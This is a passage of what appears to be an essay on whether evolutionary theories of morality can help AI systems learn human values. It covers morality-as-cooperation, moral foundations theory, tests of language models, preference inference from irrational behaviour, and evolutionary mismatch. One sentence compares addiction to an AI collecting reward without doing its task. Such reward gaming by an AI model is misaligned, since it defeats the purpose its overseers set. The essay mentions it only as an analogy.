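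The archive may lack a judgement only because no anthropologist wrote one down. The number of values the researchers found in a society correlated at 0.43 with the number of paragraphs about it. *Gods are watching and so what?*, a study of religion and cooperation, warns that research based on coded ethnographies suffers from missing data, unrepresentative samples and outdated coding schemes. Missing data probably led Curry and colleagues to underestimate how widespread the seven values are, as they argue themselves.

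More basically, they looked only for these seven behaviours, so they couldn't show that morality consists of nothing else. In a comment published with the study, the psychologist Paul Bloom points to the treatment of the dead and sexual morality, much of which he considers a by-product of disgust. He says that people who are outraged at a man for having sex with a pig are hardly upset that he is a bad cooperator. Curry and colleagues reply that sexual morality could be about cooperation too. Adultery, for example, breaks an agreement between partners. That is plausible, but they also suggest that people consider bestiality shameful because it indicates that a man can't attract a mate, which makes it the opposite of an impressive display like bravery. If the theory can explain the disapproval of bestiality in this way, it is difficult to think of a moral rule it couldn't explain.

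### Counting words in 256 societies

In *Moral universals*, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) extended the test to 256 societies, including the original 60. They listed words and phrases for each value, such as "gallant" for heroism and "split the difference" for fairness, and had a computer count these in 9,653 paragraphs on ethics instead of reading every paragraph themselves. They found fairness in 47% of the societies and every other value in at least 74%.

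The word count was right about 80% of the time when checked against 2,436 paragraphs that people had already coded. But family values appeared in only 138 of these paragraphs, so a program that always answered "no" for family values would have been right 94% of the time. The word count flagged 579 paragraphs for family values, and the human coders had found them in only 110 of those. It also found fairness in 58% of the original societies, while the human coders found it in 15%.

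A word count can't distinguish praise from blame either. A paragraph saying that a society disapproved of helping one's family would get the same score as one saying that it approved. Alfano and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They argue that since the words are about as common in texts about the new societies as in texts about the old ones, the values probably are too. This is a reasonable guess, but the study adds little to the evidence that people everywhere judge the seven behaviours good.

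The passages that the researchers read themselves are more informative. One anthropologist reported that the Navajo believed in repaying every debt, while another reported that they felt no moral obligation to reciprocate. Pashtun parents encouraged children to steal, as a sign of self-reliance. The !Kung, a foraging people in southern Africa, did not value fighting and had no ideal of brave, aggressive masculinity, and their heroes were healers.

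Alfano and colleagues interpret such cases as competition between values rather than rejection of any of them. This interpretation makes sense for the Pashtun, who admired young men's daring thefts for the courage they showed, but it fits the !Kung less well. The strict prediction still holds, because a society that doesn't prize brave fighters needn't condemn them. But an AI that assumed a !Kung man would admire a brave fighter could easily be wrong.

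### Moral foundations theory

The other theory grew out of the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's work. In 2001 he proposed the social intuitionist model, in which moral judgements usually begin as quick feelings of approval or disapproval. Reasoning mostly comes later, when people need to justify their judgements to others. If Haidt is right, an AI that relied on the reasons people give for their moral views might learn how they defend those views rather than why they hold them. But a quick feeling can also result from earlier reasoning. Someone who became a vegetarian after months of thought may later feel instant disgust at the sight of a steak.

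Moral foundations theory tries to explain which things trigger these feelings. Graham, Haidt and colleagues (2013), in *Moral Foundations Theory*, list five foundations, each linked to a problem that our ancestors faced for a very long time:

| Foundation | Ancestral problem | Original trigger | Examples of triggers today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Protecting children | Distress of one's own child | Baby seals, cute cartoon characters |
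| Fairness | Benefiting from two-way partnerships | Cheating and cooperation | Infidelity, broken vending machines |
| Loyalty | Forming cohesive coalitions | Threats to the group | Sports teams, nations |
| Authority | Forming useful relationships within hierarchies | Signs of rank | Bosses, respected professionals |
| Sanctity | Avoiding infectious diseases | Waste, sick people | Immigration, unusual sexual behaviour |

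According to the theory, genes shape people's moral views but don't fix them. In its central metaphor, genes write a first draft of the moral mind, and culture edits it. A Hindu girl who often bows to her elders will develop habits and feelings about authority that a girl from a secular American home may never have, although both started with the same draft.

Graham and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment on young rhesus monkeys that weren't yet afraid of snakes. Monkeys that watched one video of an adult reacting with fear to a plastic snake became afraid of it too. Others saw an adult react the same way to plastic flowers and didn't become afraid, so the monkeys were prepared to learn one fear but not the other. Graham and colleagues think children would likewise learn to want revenge much more easily than to love their enemies. This is the right kind of prediction, because it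 would be surprising if people learned all moral rules from others equally easily. But they call it only probable, and their evidence is about how monkeys learn fears rather than how children learn moral rules.

### The revised questionnaire

Most research on the theory has used a questionnaire that asks people how much they agree with statements about each foundation. The original version worked poorly outside the West, and even in Western samples the answers didn't fit the five categories especially well. In 2023, Atari, Haidt and colleagues published a new version in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic). They used answers from more than 8,000 people in 25 populations to gradually narrow 116 statements down to six for each foundation.

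The main change was to replace fairness with two foundations, equality (equal treatment and equal outcomes) and proportionality (rewarding people according to their contribution). This seems sensible, since one person can care about both. In an experiment that Smith and Kurzban mention in their comment on Curry's study, one player did three times as much work as another to earn some money. That player considered it fairer to divide the money by work done, while the other considered an equal split fairer. If an AI's model of the two players included only that both valued fairness, it couldn't predict which division either of them wanted.

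The evidence for a single structure of morality across cultures is mixed. Atari and colleagues report that the new questionnaire works well across cultures, but the relationships between the foundations vary. An earlier study by some of the same researchers, using the old questionnaire, found that care and fairness formed one cluster in the United States and loyalty, authority and purity formed another, while in Iran all five were closely connected. So concern for purity may predict concern for fairness less well among Americans than among Iranians.

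The new categories are partly a product of how the researchers chose the statements. They set out to measure six foundations and discarded statements that didn't fit with the others in their group, so we should expect the remaining ones to fit together better. The samples were also limited to people educated enough to complete online surveys, as Kara-Yakoubian (2024) notes in *Decoding morality across cultures*. *Using AI to identify moral categories in ancient taboo lists* argues that lists based on theory may miss moral concerns found in non-Western societies, and proposes starting from traditional lists of forbidden acts instead.

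### Evidence for the categories or for the functions?

Even a perfect set of categories wouldn't show why people have them. Graham and colleagues add a foundation to their list only if it has a good evolutionary explanation and there is evidence that it is widespread and partly innate. The questionnaire doesn't test the evolutionary explanation. Atari and colleagues split fairness in two because of earlier criticism and evidence that people's answers fell into two groups, not because they had discovered a new problem that our ancestors faced.

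Morality-as-cooperation has a similar gap. Alfano and colleagues describe it as primarily a theory of what morality does, and say it does not depend on whether instincts, customs or institutions perform that function. Ethnographies may therefore provide some evidence about the causal role of moral rules in the societies that have them, but they provide little evidence about whether natural selection favoured a mental trait because it led our ancestors to respect property.

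The two theories also divide morality into different categories, although both start from evolutionary biology. Morality-as-cooperation has separate categories for family, reciprocity, bravery and property, which Curry and colleagues say are missing from moral foundations theory. It has no separate category for care or purity, and a 2021 review, *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment*, objects that it neglects the role of disgust. If researchers can derive different lists from the same biology, the biology alone probably doesn't determine which list is right.

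Better tests are possible where the theories make different predictions. Curry and colleagues predict that people don't consider harm wrong in itself. They expect people to condemn an unprovoked assault, approve of punishment and self-defence, and be indifferent to harm in pure competition. Bloom thinks that hitting people is a basic moral violation, which even babies recognise. Researchers could test this by describing the same injury in different contexts and measuring how much disapproval remains when cooperation isn't at stake. The result would be more informative than finding the seven values in another hundred societies.

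### How culture could produce the same agreement

Cultural evolution could also explain why moral codes resemble each other. People copy their parents, their neighbours and anyone who seems successful. Groups whose rules help them keep the peace and raise children tend to grow and attract imitators. Over many generations, most surviving societies would come to have rules against theft and neglect, even if people genetically inherited little more than an ability to learn rules.

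This explanation is most helpful for differences between societies. Curry and colleagues cite Karen Ericksen and Heather Horton's 1992 survey of 168 societies. In 90 of them, people considered it legitimate for a family to avenge one of its members, and in 38 of those 90, they considered it a moral duty. A desire for revenge could be part of human nature, but whether people consider revenge right may depend on whether they have courts to turn to.

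Some researchers have traced such differences to particular institutions. Jonathan Schulz, Joseph Henrich and colleagues argued in 2019 that the medieval Western Church changed European psychology by banning marriage between cousins and weakening extended families. Using 24 psychological measures, they found that populations with longer exposure to the Church tended to be more individualistic, less conformist and more cooperative with strangers. They found similar patterns among regions within Europe, so the results are less likely to reflect only differences between Europe and the rest of the world.

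Another proposal is that belief in gods who punish wrongdoing helped people cooperate in larger groups. According to *Gods are watching and so what?*, studies of ethnographic archives find that such beliefs are more common in larger societies. But these studies have the same weaknesses as other research on the archives, and large societies may have adopted these beliefs after they grew.

None of this rules out evolved moral tendencies. Curry and colleagues also predict that people will give more weight to whichever kinds of cooperation benefit them most, so they too would expect strong family obligations where people depend on their relatives. As with jealousy, the choice of explanation matters mainly when conditions change. When someone moves to a city where they no longer need their cousins' help, their sense of duty to those cousins may remain if it comes from customs that developed over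 centuries, but it should weaken sooner if it responds directly to how much they depend on them.

### The case of the stolen sheep

The philosopher David Wong, also commenting on Curry's study, gives an example from ancient China. Confucius held that a son who knows his father has stolen a sheep shouldn't report him to the authorities. The later Confucian philosopher Xunzi held that a son should follow what is right, rather than his father, when the two conflict.

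Both philosophers valued family and justice, which fits the finding that people everywhere approve of helping kin and respecting property, but they differed about which mattered more. Suppose concealing the theft is an offence of 5 units against justice, and reporting it is an offence of 6 units against the family. Someone who weights justice at 0.6 and family at 0.4 will compare 0.6 × 5 = 3 with 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 and report the father. Someone with the opposite weights will compare 2 with 3.6 and keep quiet. The evidence from the 60 societies suggests only that both weights are usually greater than zero.

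Conflicts like this aren't rare. Besides the case of the Chuuk, Curry and colleagues found 18 examples of the seven values conflicting, and family was on one side in 14 of them. They could record only whether a value was present, not how strongly people held it or how people settled conflicts. Family seemed to them to come before the group in some societies and after it in others.

Hamilton's rule and the welfare trade-off ratio both concern how much one person will sacrifice for another, but what people feel inclined to do for their relatives can differ from what they think is right. Smith and Kurzban describe a study in which people were more willing to kill one sibling to save five siblings than to kill one stranger to save five strangers, yet judged both acts equally wrong. A theory of kinship may therefore not supply the missing weight, and an AI that had to advise the son would need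 to ask him both what he feels inclined to do and what he thinks is right.

### Language models and moral foundations

Researchers have also given moral foundations tests to language models. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gave 21 models from six companies 116 short scenarios and asked them to rate how wrong the act in each one was, from 0 to 4. The scenarios came from an earlier survey of Americans. In one, a teenager laughs at an amputee on the subway, and in another, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year.

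The models ranked the kinds of violation in roughly the same order as people did, but on average they were harsher than people about violations of care, fairness and liberty (a sixth foundation in this test), and more lenient about loyalty, authority and sanctity. The biggest gap was in loyalty. For almost every company, the larger and more capable models were further from the human average. These figures describe models from early 2025, which companies have since replaced with much more capable ones.

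Kirgis describes the pattern as a liberal slant, since American liberals also put more emphasis on care and fairness than conservatives do. But a typical liberal would also differ from the national average in this direction, so distance from the average isn't by itself evidence that a model has bad values. The human ratings come from a single survey published in 2015, and some views may have changed since. The study can't show whether the differences come from the text the models learned from or from later training. Kirgis suggests that the models may be lenient about disloyalty because companies train them to be honest, and honesty often conflicts with loyalty.

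It is also unclear what the scores measure. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) review psychological tests on language models in *Large language model psychometrics*. They treat such scores as patterns in what a model writes, not evidence of an inner psychological state. They warn that answers can change with the wording of the prompt, that a model may have seen the test during training, and that a concept like "values" may not mean the same thing for a model as for a person.

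In the study, language models that were lenient about disloyalty also tended to be lenient about disobedience and impurity, much as the theory expects of people. The models didn't evolve under pressure to raise children or avoid parasites, so they presumably learned this pattern from human writing and from training on human feedback. The pattern in those sources may itself come from people's evolved minds, so the result doesn't refute the theory. But it shows that a learner can acquire something like the moral foundations without inheriting them, so the pattern alone is weak evidence that humans inherit them.

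The test is also a poor guide to how a model would advise the sheep thief's son. Each of its scenarios is meant to violate only one foundation. A model could therefore match the average American's ratings exactly and still disagree with most Americans about whether the son should report his father.

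## Can evolutionary function separate what people value from their mistakes?

Watching the sheep thief's son wouldn't show what he values either. If he keeps quiet, he may care more about his father than about justice, or he may care more about justice but be too frightened to report the theft. An AI that learns from behaviour has to work out how much of it reflects what people want and how much comes from fear, haste, habit or miscalculation. Evolutionary function seems a promising way to make this distinction, because someone who knows what a desire is for may be able to tell when it has gone wrong.

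### Three explanations of an evening habit

Suppose a woman eats cake most evenings and says she wishes she didn't. To explain this, an AI needs a goal and a planner, which is whatever turns her goal into actions, biases included. The goal can be a reward function, as in the soup example. Here are three pairs that fit, with invented numbers:

| | What she wants | How she plans |
|---|---|---|
| Impatient dieter | Cake is worth +6 when she eats it and −10 the next morning | She gives too little weight to anything in the future |
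| Cake lover | Cake is worth +6 when she eats it and −3 the next morning, and sounding health-conscious is worth +1 | Perfectly |
| Inverted planner | Cake is worth −6 when she eats it and +3 the next morning, and sounding health-conscious is worth −1 | She always chooses whatever is worst for her |

The impatient dieter gains 6 from eating cake in the evening and loses 10 the next morning. She divides the value of a future event by one plus the number of steps until it happens, with one step from afternoon to evening and another from evening to the next morning. In the afternoon, she values eating the cake at 6/2 − 10/3 = −0.33, so she sincerely wishes that she won't eat it. In the evening, she values it at 6 − 10/2 = 1, so she eats it. Psychologists call this pattern hyperbolic discounting. The cake lover gains 6 − 3 = 3 from eating the cake and another 1 from complaining about it. The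 inverted planner loses 3 from eating the cake and 1 from complaining, and she does both because she chooses what is worse for her.

What she says doesn't show which pair is correct, because speech is also behaviour, and each pair explains it. But the pairs have very different implications for an AI that does her shopping. If she is an impatient dieter, it should stop buying cake. If she is a cake lover, it should buy her favourite. If she is an inverted planner, it should keep her away from cake, and also from her friends, her job and everything else she chooses.

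### Why simplicity doesn't pick the right pair

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem is general. For any behaviour and any goal, some planner would turn that goal into that behaviour. The proof is trivial because a planner can produce the same behaviour whatever the goal is. Further observation doesn't help, because the result holds even if the AI already knows what the person would do in every situation. The uncertainty about whether the woman in the rain was hurrying home for soup or for her daughter is less serious, because an AI could reduce it by watching her on other days.

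Scientists who have too many hypotheses usually prefer the simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair, and they argue that this doesn't help either:

- Anyone who has a program for a goal and a planner can run the planner on the goal and get the behaviour. So no pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself.
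- Some absurd pairs are barely longer than that. One is "she wants nothing and just behaves like this". Another is "she gets a point for doing whatever she does".
- A programmer can turn any pair into its inverted version by adding two minus signs, so the inverted version is about as simple as the original.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a sensible pair is much more complicated than the absurd ones, because it has to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full description of human planning would have to include such details. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, so a sensible pair contains information about whoever judged it sensible. They acknowledge that this part of the argument is a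 conjecture.

The point about minus signs is stronger, but it depends on the choice of programming language. In the usual formula, each extra bit of program halves a hypothesis's probability. If the minus signs added ten bits, the original pair would be about a thousand times as probable as the inverted one. But in a language that records penalties instead of rewards and searches for the lowest number instead of the highest, the inverted pair might be the shorter one. Someone who chose the language because it gave the sensible answer would be relying on their own view of what is sensible.

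Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an AI needs normative assumptions about which parts of behaviour express values and which are errors, and that it cannot derive these assumptions from behaviour. They compare this to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. People must already share some normative assumptions, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational.

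Looking inside a person's head would only partly help separate their values from their mistakes. In one example, Alice has a strong poker hand, Bob is playing very confidently, and Alice calls his bet. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. Someone who could read her reasoning could tell which, but with a real brain they would first have to know what its parts represent.

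### Which assumptions work?

Researchers can't avoid making assumptions, so later work has mostly examined how well particular assumptions perform. The usual one is that people do roughly what is best for them. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that economists and computer scientists independently developed similar methods based on it. The assumption can work very well. Researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer what travellers want from a route, and the resulting recommendations were 16–24% better. But few people regularly regret their route to work, and the assumption is least reliable for choices like the cake, where people say they act against their own wishes.

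In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that a very small error in the assumed planner can cause a very large error in the inferred goal. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with various biases and had a program infer their goals. When the program treated systematic biases as random slips, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guess.

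More encouragingly, when the program in these simulations knew a person's bias, her choices often revealed more about her values than a rational person's did. For example, a rational driver may merge into traffic in the same way whether or not she likes speed, while a short-sighted driver who likes speed will start to overtake. Even when the program knew only the type of bias and not its exact strength, it did better than when it assumed random slips. So if an AI somehow knew that the woman was an impatient dieter, her lapses would be useful evidence of how much she likes cake.

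An AI might also try to learn the bias. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, had a neural network learn how simulated people plan. They assumed that people plan similarly in similar tasks. They also assumed either that people are close to rational or that the AI knows their goals in some tasks, and either of these assumptions rules out the inverted planner. The network did better than a program that assumed the wrong bias, but the harm from its imprecision outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* adds that such methods typically assume that a person's way of acting doesn't change over time, which is doubtful for someone trying to give up cake.

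The most recent work, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), models people as planning only a limited number of steps ahead, with the number varying by situation. Its method correctly predicted 65% of actions by 52 people in a simulated road-crossing task and 72% by 47 people in a driving task, compared with 55% and 63% for the standard method. Better predictions don't show that the inferred goals are right, since inverting both the planner and the goals would give the same predictions. But the inferred foresight also correlated with people's own reports of anxiety and impulsivity, which is some independent evidence that the method captured how they plan.

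Even knowing exactly how someone plans may not be enough to separate their values from their mistakes. Another paper by Skalse and Abate, *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024), considers hyperbolic discounting, which seems to fit people better than the standard assumption of a constant discount rate. They imagine someone for whom a gym membership is worth −1, exercising −16 and the benefits 30. Before joining, she values the plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so she joins. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she goes home. They prove that behaviour alone generally doesn't reveal enough about such a person's goals to identify the best course of action. They also point out that "best" has no single meaning here, because her preferences change over time. Similarly, no description of the impatient dieter's discounting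 determines whether an AI should follow her afternoon or her evening preferences.

### How a taste for sugar can misfire

Evolutionary function might provide the missing assumption through mismatch, a difference between ancestral and present conditions that makes an adaptation misfire. *A teleofunctional account of evolutionary mismatch* defines it more precisely as a change in the environment that prevents traits from producing their selected effects, or makes them worse at it. In *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition*, Yong, Lim and colleagues (2026) distinguish three ways this happens. A cue can become stronger or weaker, as when male jewel beetles try to mate with beer bottles that are shinier and larger than any female. Something new can replace the cue, as when moths steer by street lamps instead of the moon. Or a normal response to a normal cue can have a new result, as when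 migrating birds fly into glass buildings.

The human taste for sugar is a standard example. *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Sweet Taste Liking and Related Traits* reports that most newborn mammals, including humans, prefer sweetness. According to *The Human Sweet Tooth*, sweetness was a useful signal because sweet things contain calories and are rarely poisonous.

A small model with invented numbers shows how such a taste could have raised fitness in the past but not now. Suppose an ancestor finds honey and can't tell whether food will soon run short. If it does, having eaten the honey adds 5 units to her fitness. If it doesn't, she loses 1 unit from the effort and extra weight. If shortages follow 40% of such finds, always eating sweet things adds an average of 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.4 units per find. If shortages now follow only 1%, the same habit changes fitness by an average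 of 0.01 × 5 − 0.99 × 1 = −0.94 units. The habit raises average fitness only if shortages follow more than one find in six.

In this model, eating honey was a waste 60% of the time even for our ancestors. So an AI couldn't identify misfires by checking whether each act was useful. It would have to know how often the habit was useful in the past, and nobody has measured that.

Real diets are also more complicated than the model. According to *Oral health in transition*, honey and bee larvae provide about 11–15% of the calories that the Hadza, a foraging people in Tanzania, eat in the bush. On a diet of 2,000 calories a day, that would be 220 to 300 calories, about a modest slice of cake. If our ancestors ate similarly, the woman's cake is less novel than the rest of her diet and how little she moves. *Is eating behavior manipulated by the gastrointestinal microbiota?* argues that past scarcity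 isn't enough to explain unhealthy eating, and considers whether gut microbes influence what people eat. If they do, some cravings may benefit the microbes without ever having benefited the person.

Claims about mismatch therefore need testing. *Applying an evolutionary mismatch framework to understand disease susceptibility* gives three criteria. The first is that the condition should be more common or severe in the new environment than in the ancestral one. Researchers can't observe the ancestral environment, so they usually compare industrial societies with small subsistence societies. But according to *Homo sapiens, industrialisation and the environmental mismatch hypothesis*, good studies of how industrialisation affects biological function and fitness are scarce.

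### What else would count as a mistake

Suppose, however, that the evidence for mismatch is good. An AI could then adopt the normative assumption that acting on a desire is a mistake if the desire no longer has the effect for which selection favoured it. Roger Dearnaley, who writes about AI alignment, similarly uses mismatch as a theory of human error. The assumption seems to give the right answer about the cake. The craving used to help people survive shortages but no longer does, so the AI would conclude that the woman is an impatient dieter.

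But this answer depends on how the AI describes the function. If the function of a sweet tooth is to help people survive shortages, eating cake is a misfire. If it is to obtain calories, eating cake is a success and drinking diet cola is the misfire. *Disrupting the Gut–Brain Axis* describes calorie-free sweeteners as a mismatch because they separate sweetness from calories. Yet a woman who switched from cake to diet cola to lose weight would not consider the switch a mistake.

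Equating mismatch with error also gives the wrong answer about contraception and adoption. A couple who use contraception are acting on a desire that no longer has the effect it was selected for. The same is true of parental love when people adopt an unrelated child, because that love spread by helping people raise their own children. Under Hamilton's rule, no benefit to the adopted child could make up for any reproductive cost to the parents, because their relatedness is zero. Yong and colleagues list very low fertility alongside obesity and loneliness as a consequence of mismatch. They are explaining social problems, not telling an AI what to correct, but an AI that equated mismatch with error would have to treat the couple's use of contraception as a mistake, as it would the woman's eating cake.

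If small families are still adaptive, as some demographers think, contraception would not be a mistake by the standard of evolutionary function. But it would be strange if whether a couple was making a mistake depended on how many great-grandchildren they could expect.

A more natural repair is to count a misfire as a mistake only if the person regrets it. This gives the right answers about cake, contraception and adoption, but regret, not function, now distinguishes the cases. Considering function even gives the wrong answer when someone regrets a desire that is working as it always did. If jealousy is an adaptation to the threat of infidelity, a man who reads his wife's messages may be doing just what selection favoured. The repaired rule would then not count this as a mistake, even though he is ashamed of it.

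A deeper reason why function can't separate goals from planning errors is that selection acts on what creatures do. Suppose an ancestor finds fruit that will give her a stomach ache worth −10 the next day. If she values the sweetness at 6 and, like the impatient dieter, gives the next day half weight, eating the fruit is worth 6 − 10/2 = 1 to her. If she values the sweetness at 11 and doesn't discount the future, eating it is worth 11 − 10 = 1. She eats it either way, with the same effect on her fitness. The two designs would lead to different choices in some other situations, and selection could then favour one of them. But it could never favour a normal planner over an inverted one that did the same things in every situation, unless one of them needed fewer of the body's resources to build or run.

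Armstrong and Mindermann briefly consider an evolutionary solution. Many biases might turn out to be efficient ways of using a limited brain in ancestral environments, which could indicate how people plan. They reject the idea because it would be extremely hard to carry out and because it assumes that people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's. The first reason is good. The second seems too strong, because selecting for fitness can produce agents with other goals, such as playing with boxes in the simulations by Singh and colleagues. But the best goals in those simulations depended on the agent's limitations, so working out how our ancestors planned would also require knowing what they found rewarding.

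### Reflection, enjoyment and words

An AI could instead assume that people value what they would endorse on reflection, what they enjoy, or what they say they value. The table compares these assumptions with evolutionary function. Here we assume that the function of a sweet tooth is to help people survive food shortages, and that the people involved have fairly typical feelings.

| Choice | Evolutionary function | Reflection | Enjoyment | Words |
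|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eating cake most evenings | Mistake | Mistake | Value | Mistake |
| Using contraception | Mistake | Value | Value | Value |
| Adopting a child | Mistake | Value | Mixed | Value |
| Reading a wife's messages out of jealousy | Value | Mistake | Mistake | Depends who asks |
| Getting up at night for one's own baby | Value | Value | Mistake | Value |

Enjoyment is the easiest of these to confuse with value. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* distinguishes the capacity to experience things as good or bad from the preferences people form partly as a result, and argues that standard methods described as inferring rewards actually infer preferences. For example, the woman can enjoy her cake while preferring not to eat it, and a tired father can be sure he wants to get up even though he hates doing it.

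What people say they value is easy to collect and gives them some control over the outcome, but it is unreliable too. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) assumes that people have true preferences, which their stated preferences may obscure, particularly when they lack time or attention or when someone misleads them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of questions can change how people describe their values. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can't use people's reports of their values to check their methods, because the reports may be biased.

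In the table, reflection gives the answers that most people would probably accept, but nobody has specified it well enough for an AI to apply. The woman might give up cake after reading about heart disease, then take it up again after the funeral of a friend who never allowed herself any pleasures. Armstrong and Mindermann describe such philosophical proposals as underdefined and disputed. They mention a 1974 experiment in which people sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument about which of their choices was rational. An AI also can't observe what someone would think after ideal reflection, so it needs a model of the person to predict it.

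Preferring reflection because its answers seem right is a normative assumption. But Armstrong and Mindermann showed that some such assumption is unavoidable, so the alternatives to reflection need one too. An assumption that people recognise as their own also has an advantage over one that counts adoption as a mistake, like overeating. It is a separate question whether an evolved function has any moral authority that could outweigh people's own view.

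### Mammalian emotions as a starting guess

*Mammalian Value Systems* (Sarma and Hay, 2016) proposes a more modest role for evolution. An AI would learn human values from behaviour, but would start with a rough idea of what they are. The paper informally divides human values into three parts: values we share with other mammals, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural evolution. The AI would start with the mammalian part and learn the rest.

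For the mammalian part, they use a list by the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp and his co-author Lucy Biven of seven emotional systems, each associated with particular brain regions or chemicals:

- seeking, which drives exploration and the search for food
- rage, directed at specific threats
- fear, which at first makes an animal freeze
- lust
- care, especially for offspring
- panic and grief, as when a young animal loses its mother
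- play

This proposal avoids some difficulties of earlier ones. Researchers can look for these systems in rats and dogs, which they can't do for traits found only in humans. Since the list is only a starting guess, the AI can correct it.

Sarma and Hay expect a better starting guess to let an AI learn from fewer examples, and so do less harm while it learns. They imagine a household robot that realises the family dog is nutritious but not that the family loves it. Suppose the robot considers only two hypotheses: the owners love the dog, or they are fattening it for dinner. Suppose also that each walk or trip to the vet is twice as likely if they love it. If the robot starts at even odds, it needs seven such observations to become 99% confident that they love the dog. If prior knowledge about care starts it at 95%, it needs three. But a wrong starting guess would slow learning. Sarma and Hay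 note that on a farm an animal can be both a companion and food. A robot that started with only 5% confidence in the truth would need eleven equally informative observations to reach 99%.

When two hypotheses predict the same behaviour, a starting guess does more than save time, because observation can't correct it. No number of walks can distinguish owners who love their dog from owners who hate it and plan in reverse, so the robot will keep whatever odds it starts with. Here the assumption that care is normally a reason to help an animal is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann call for. It is very plausible, but people made it long before anyone studied the brains of mammals.

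The list is less useful for deciding whether eating the cake is a mistake. Seeking may help explain why the woman goes to the fridge, but the same system leads people to do things they are proud of. *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety* (Sarma, Safron and Hay, 2018) gives a slightly different version of the three parts: rewards shared by all mammals, rewards with specifically human additions such as storytelling and gift-giving, and the products of deliberation about our values. The woman's craving belongs mainly to the first part, and her wish to stop belongs to the third. This division describes her conflict well, but it doesn't determine which side an AI should take.

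Another of Sarma and Hay's ideas may help her more. If one friend wants Indian food because it is spicy and another wants Italian because of the noodles, they could both be happy with Thai. Similarly, the woman may want cake because it marks the end of her working day. An AI that found this out could suggest another way to mark it. It would rely on the cake's causal role in her life now and wouldn't need to know why her ancestors liked sugar.

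### What would test the proposal?

The proposal depends on a disputed view of emotion. In *AI Safety and Reproducibility* (2017), Sarma and Hay, with the psychologist Adam Safron, acknowledge that scientists disagree about how far emotions are innate. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, for example, thinks people largely construct their emotions through social inference, and suggests that much of the research behind lists like Panksepp's rests on questionable interpretations. Sarma and colleagues call for a joint effort to identify the most important underlying findings and try to replicate them. This is sensible, but replication can't settle the whole dispute, because Barrett also disagrees about what the findings mean.

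They also suggest testing simulated animals for addictive behaviour, which they compare to an AI finding a way to collect reward without doing its task. Evolutionary function is a more reasonable standard of error for these animals than for people, because a simulated fruit fly can't report regret and a researcher has little else to go on.

Sarma and Hay would test the mammalian starting point by inferring goals from videos of people and other mammals, then comparing the results. If the proposal is right, the two sets of goals should overlap, presumably more than the goals of people and non-mammals do. However, a program that infers goals from videos has to assume something about how the people or animals in them plan. Making the same assumption about dogs and people could produce some of the overlap by itself.

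Testing whether the starting guess helps would be more informative. Researchers could start one of two otherwise identical systems with Panksepp's list, show both the same few choices by each of several hundred people, and compare how well they predict those people's later choices. They should also test a list of seven arbitrary categories, to see whether any structure would help. When Sarma and Hay wrote their paper, the natural alternative was a system that knew almost nothing about people. Today's language models have already learned a lot about what people value from human writing, including that people love their dogs, so the list would have to improve predictions beyond what that knowledge allows.

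To find out whether the list helps with mistakes, the researchers would also have to ask people months later which choices they regretted, and check whether the system that started with the list had predicted their answers better. Even if it had, a choice would count as a mistake in this test because the person regretted it.

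## Can evolutionary psychology define "human values" for an AI?

Sarma and Hay used evolution to give an AI a first guess about human values, which it could correct later. In *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* (2025), Roger Dearnaley, an independent alignment researcher, goes further and proposes using evolution to define what the AI is trying to learn.

Dearnaley imagines that nearly aligned AIs already exist, want to do value learning, and ask what "human values" means. He would answer that human values are the adaptations concerning outcomes that people evolved as social animals. His examples include liking flowers, seashores, honesty and temperatures of about 24°C. The definition is for an AI that already wants to help and needs to know where to look for human values. It wouldn't make an AI care about the things people value.

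These adaptations consist of self-interested desires, such as wanting all the money in the local banks, and evolved compromises that let people live together, such as accepting that nearly all of that money belongs to others.

### What the definition would replace

The best-known answer is coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) introduces the idea with an example in which Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his instructions without helping him. Fred's volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is to have box B.

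Boxes are the easy case. Yudkowsky wants the AI to work out what people would want under four conditions:

- They knew more, as when Fred finds out where the diamond is.
- They thought faster. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might see a simpler way after another week of thought.
- They were more the people they wished they were. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred is never a reason to kill. If he would be horrified at his plan once the hatred faded, killing Steve isn't part of his volition.
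- They had grown up farther together, because people develop their views in company and not in a padded cell.

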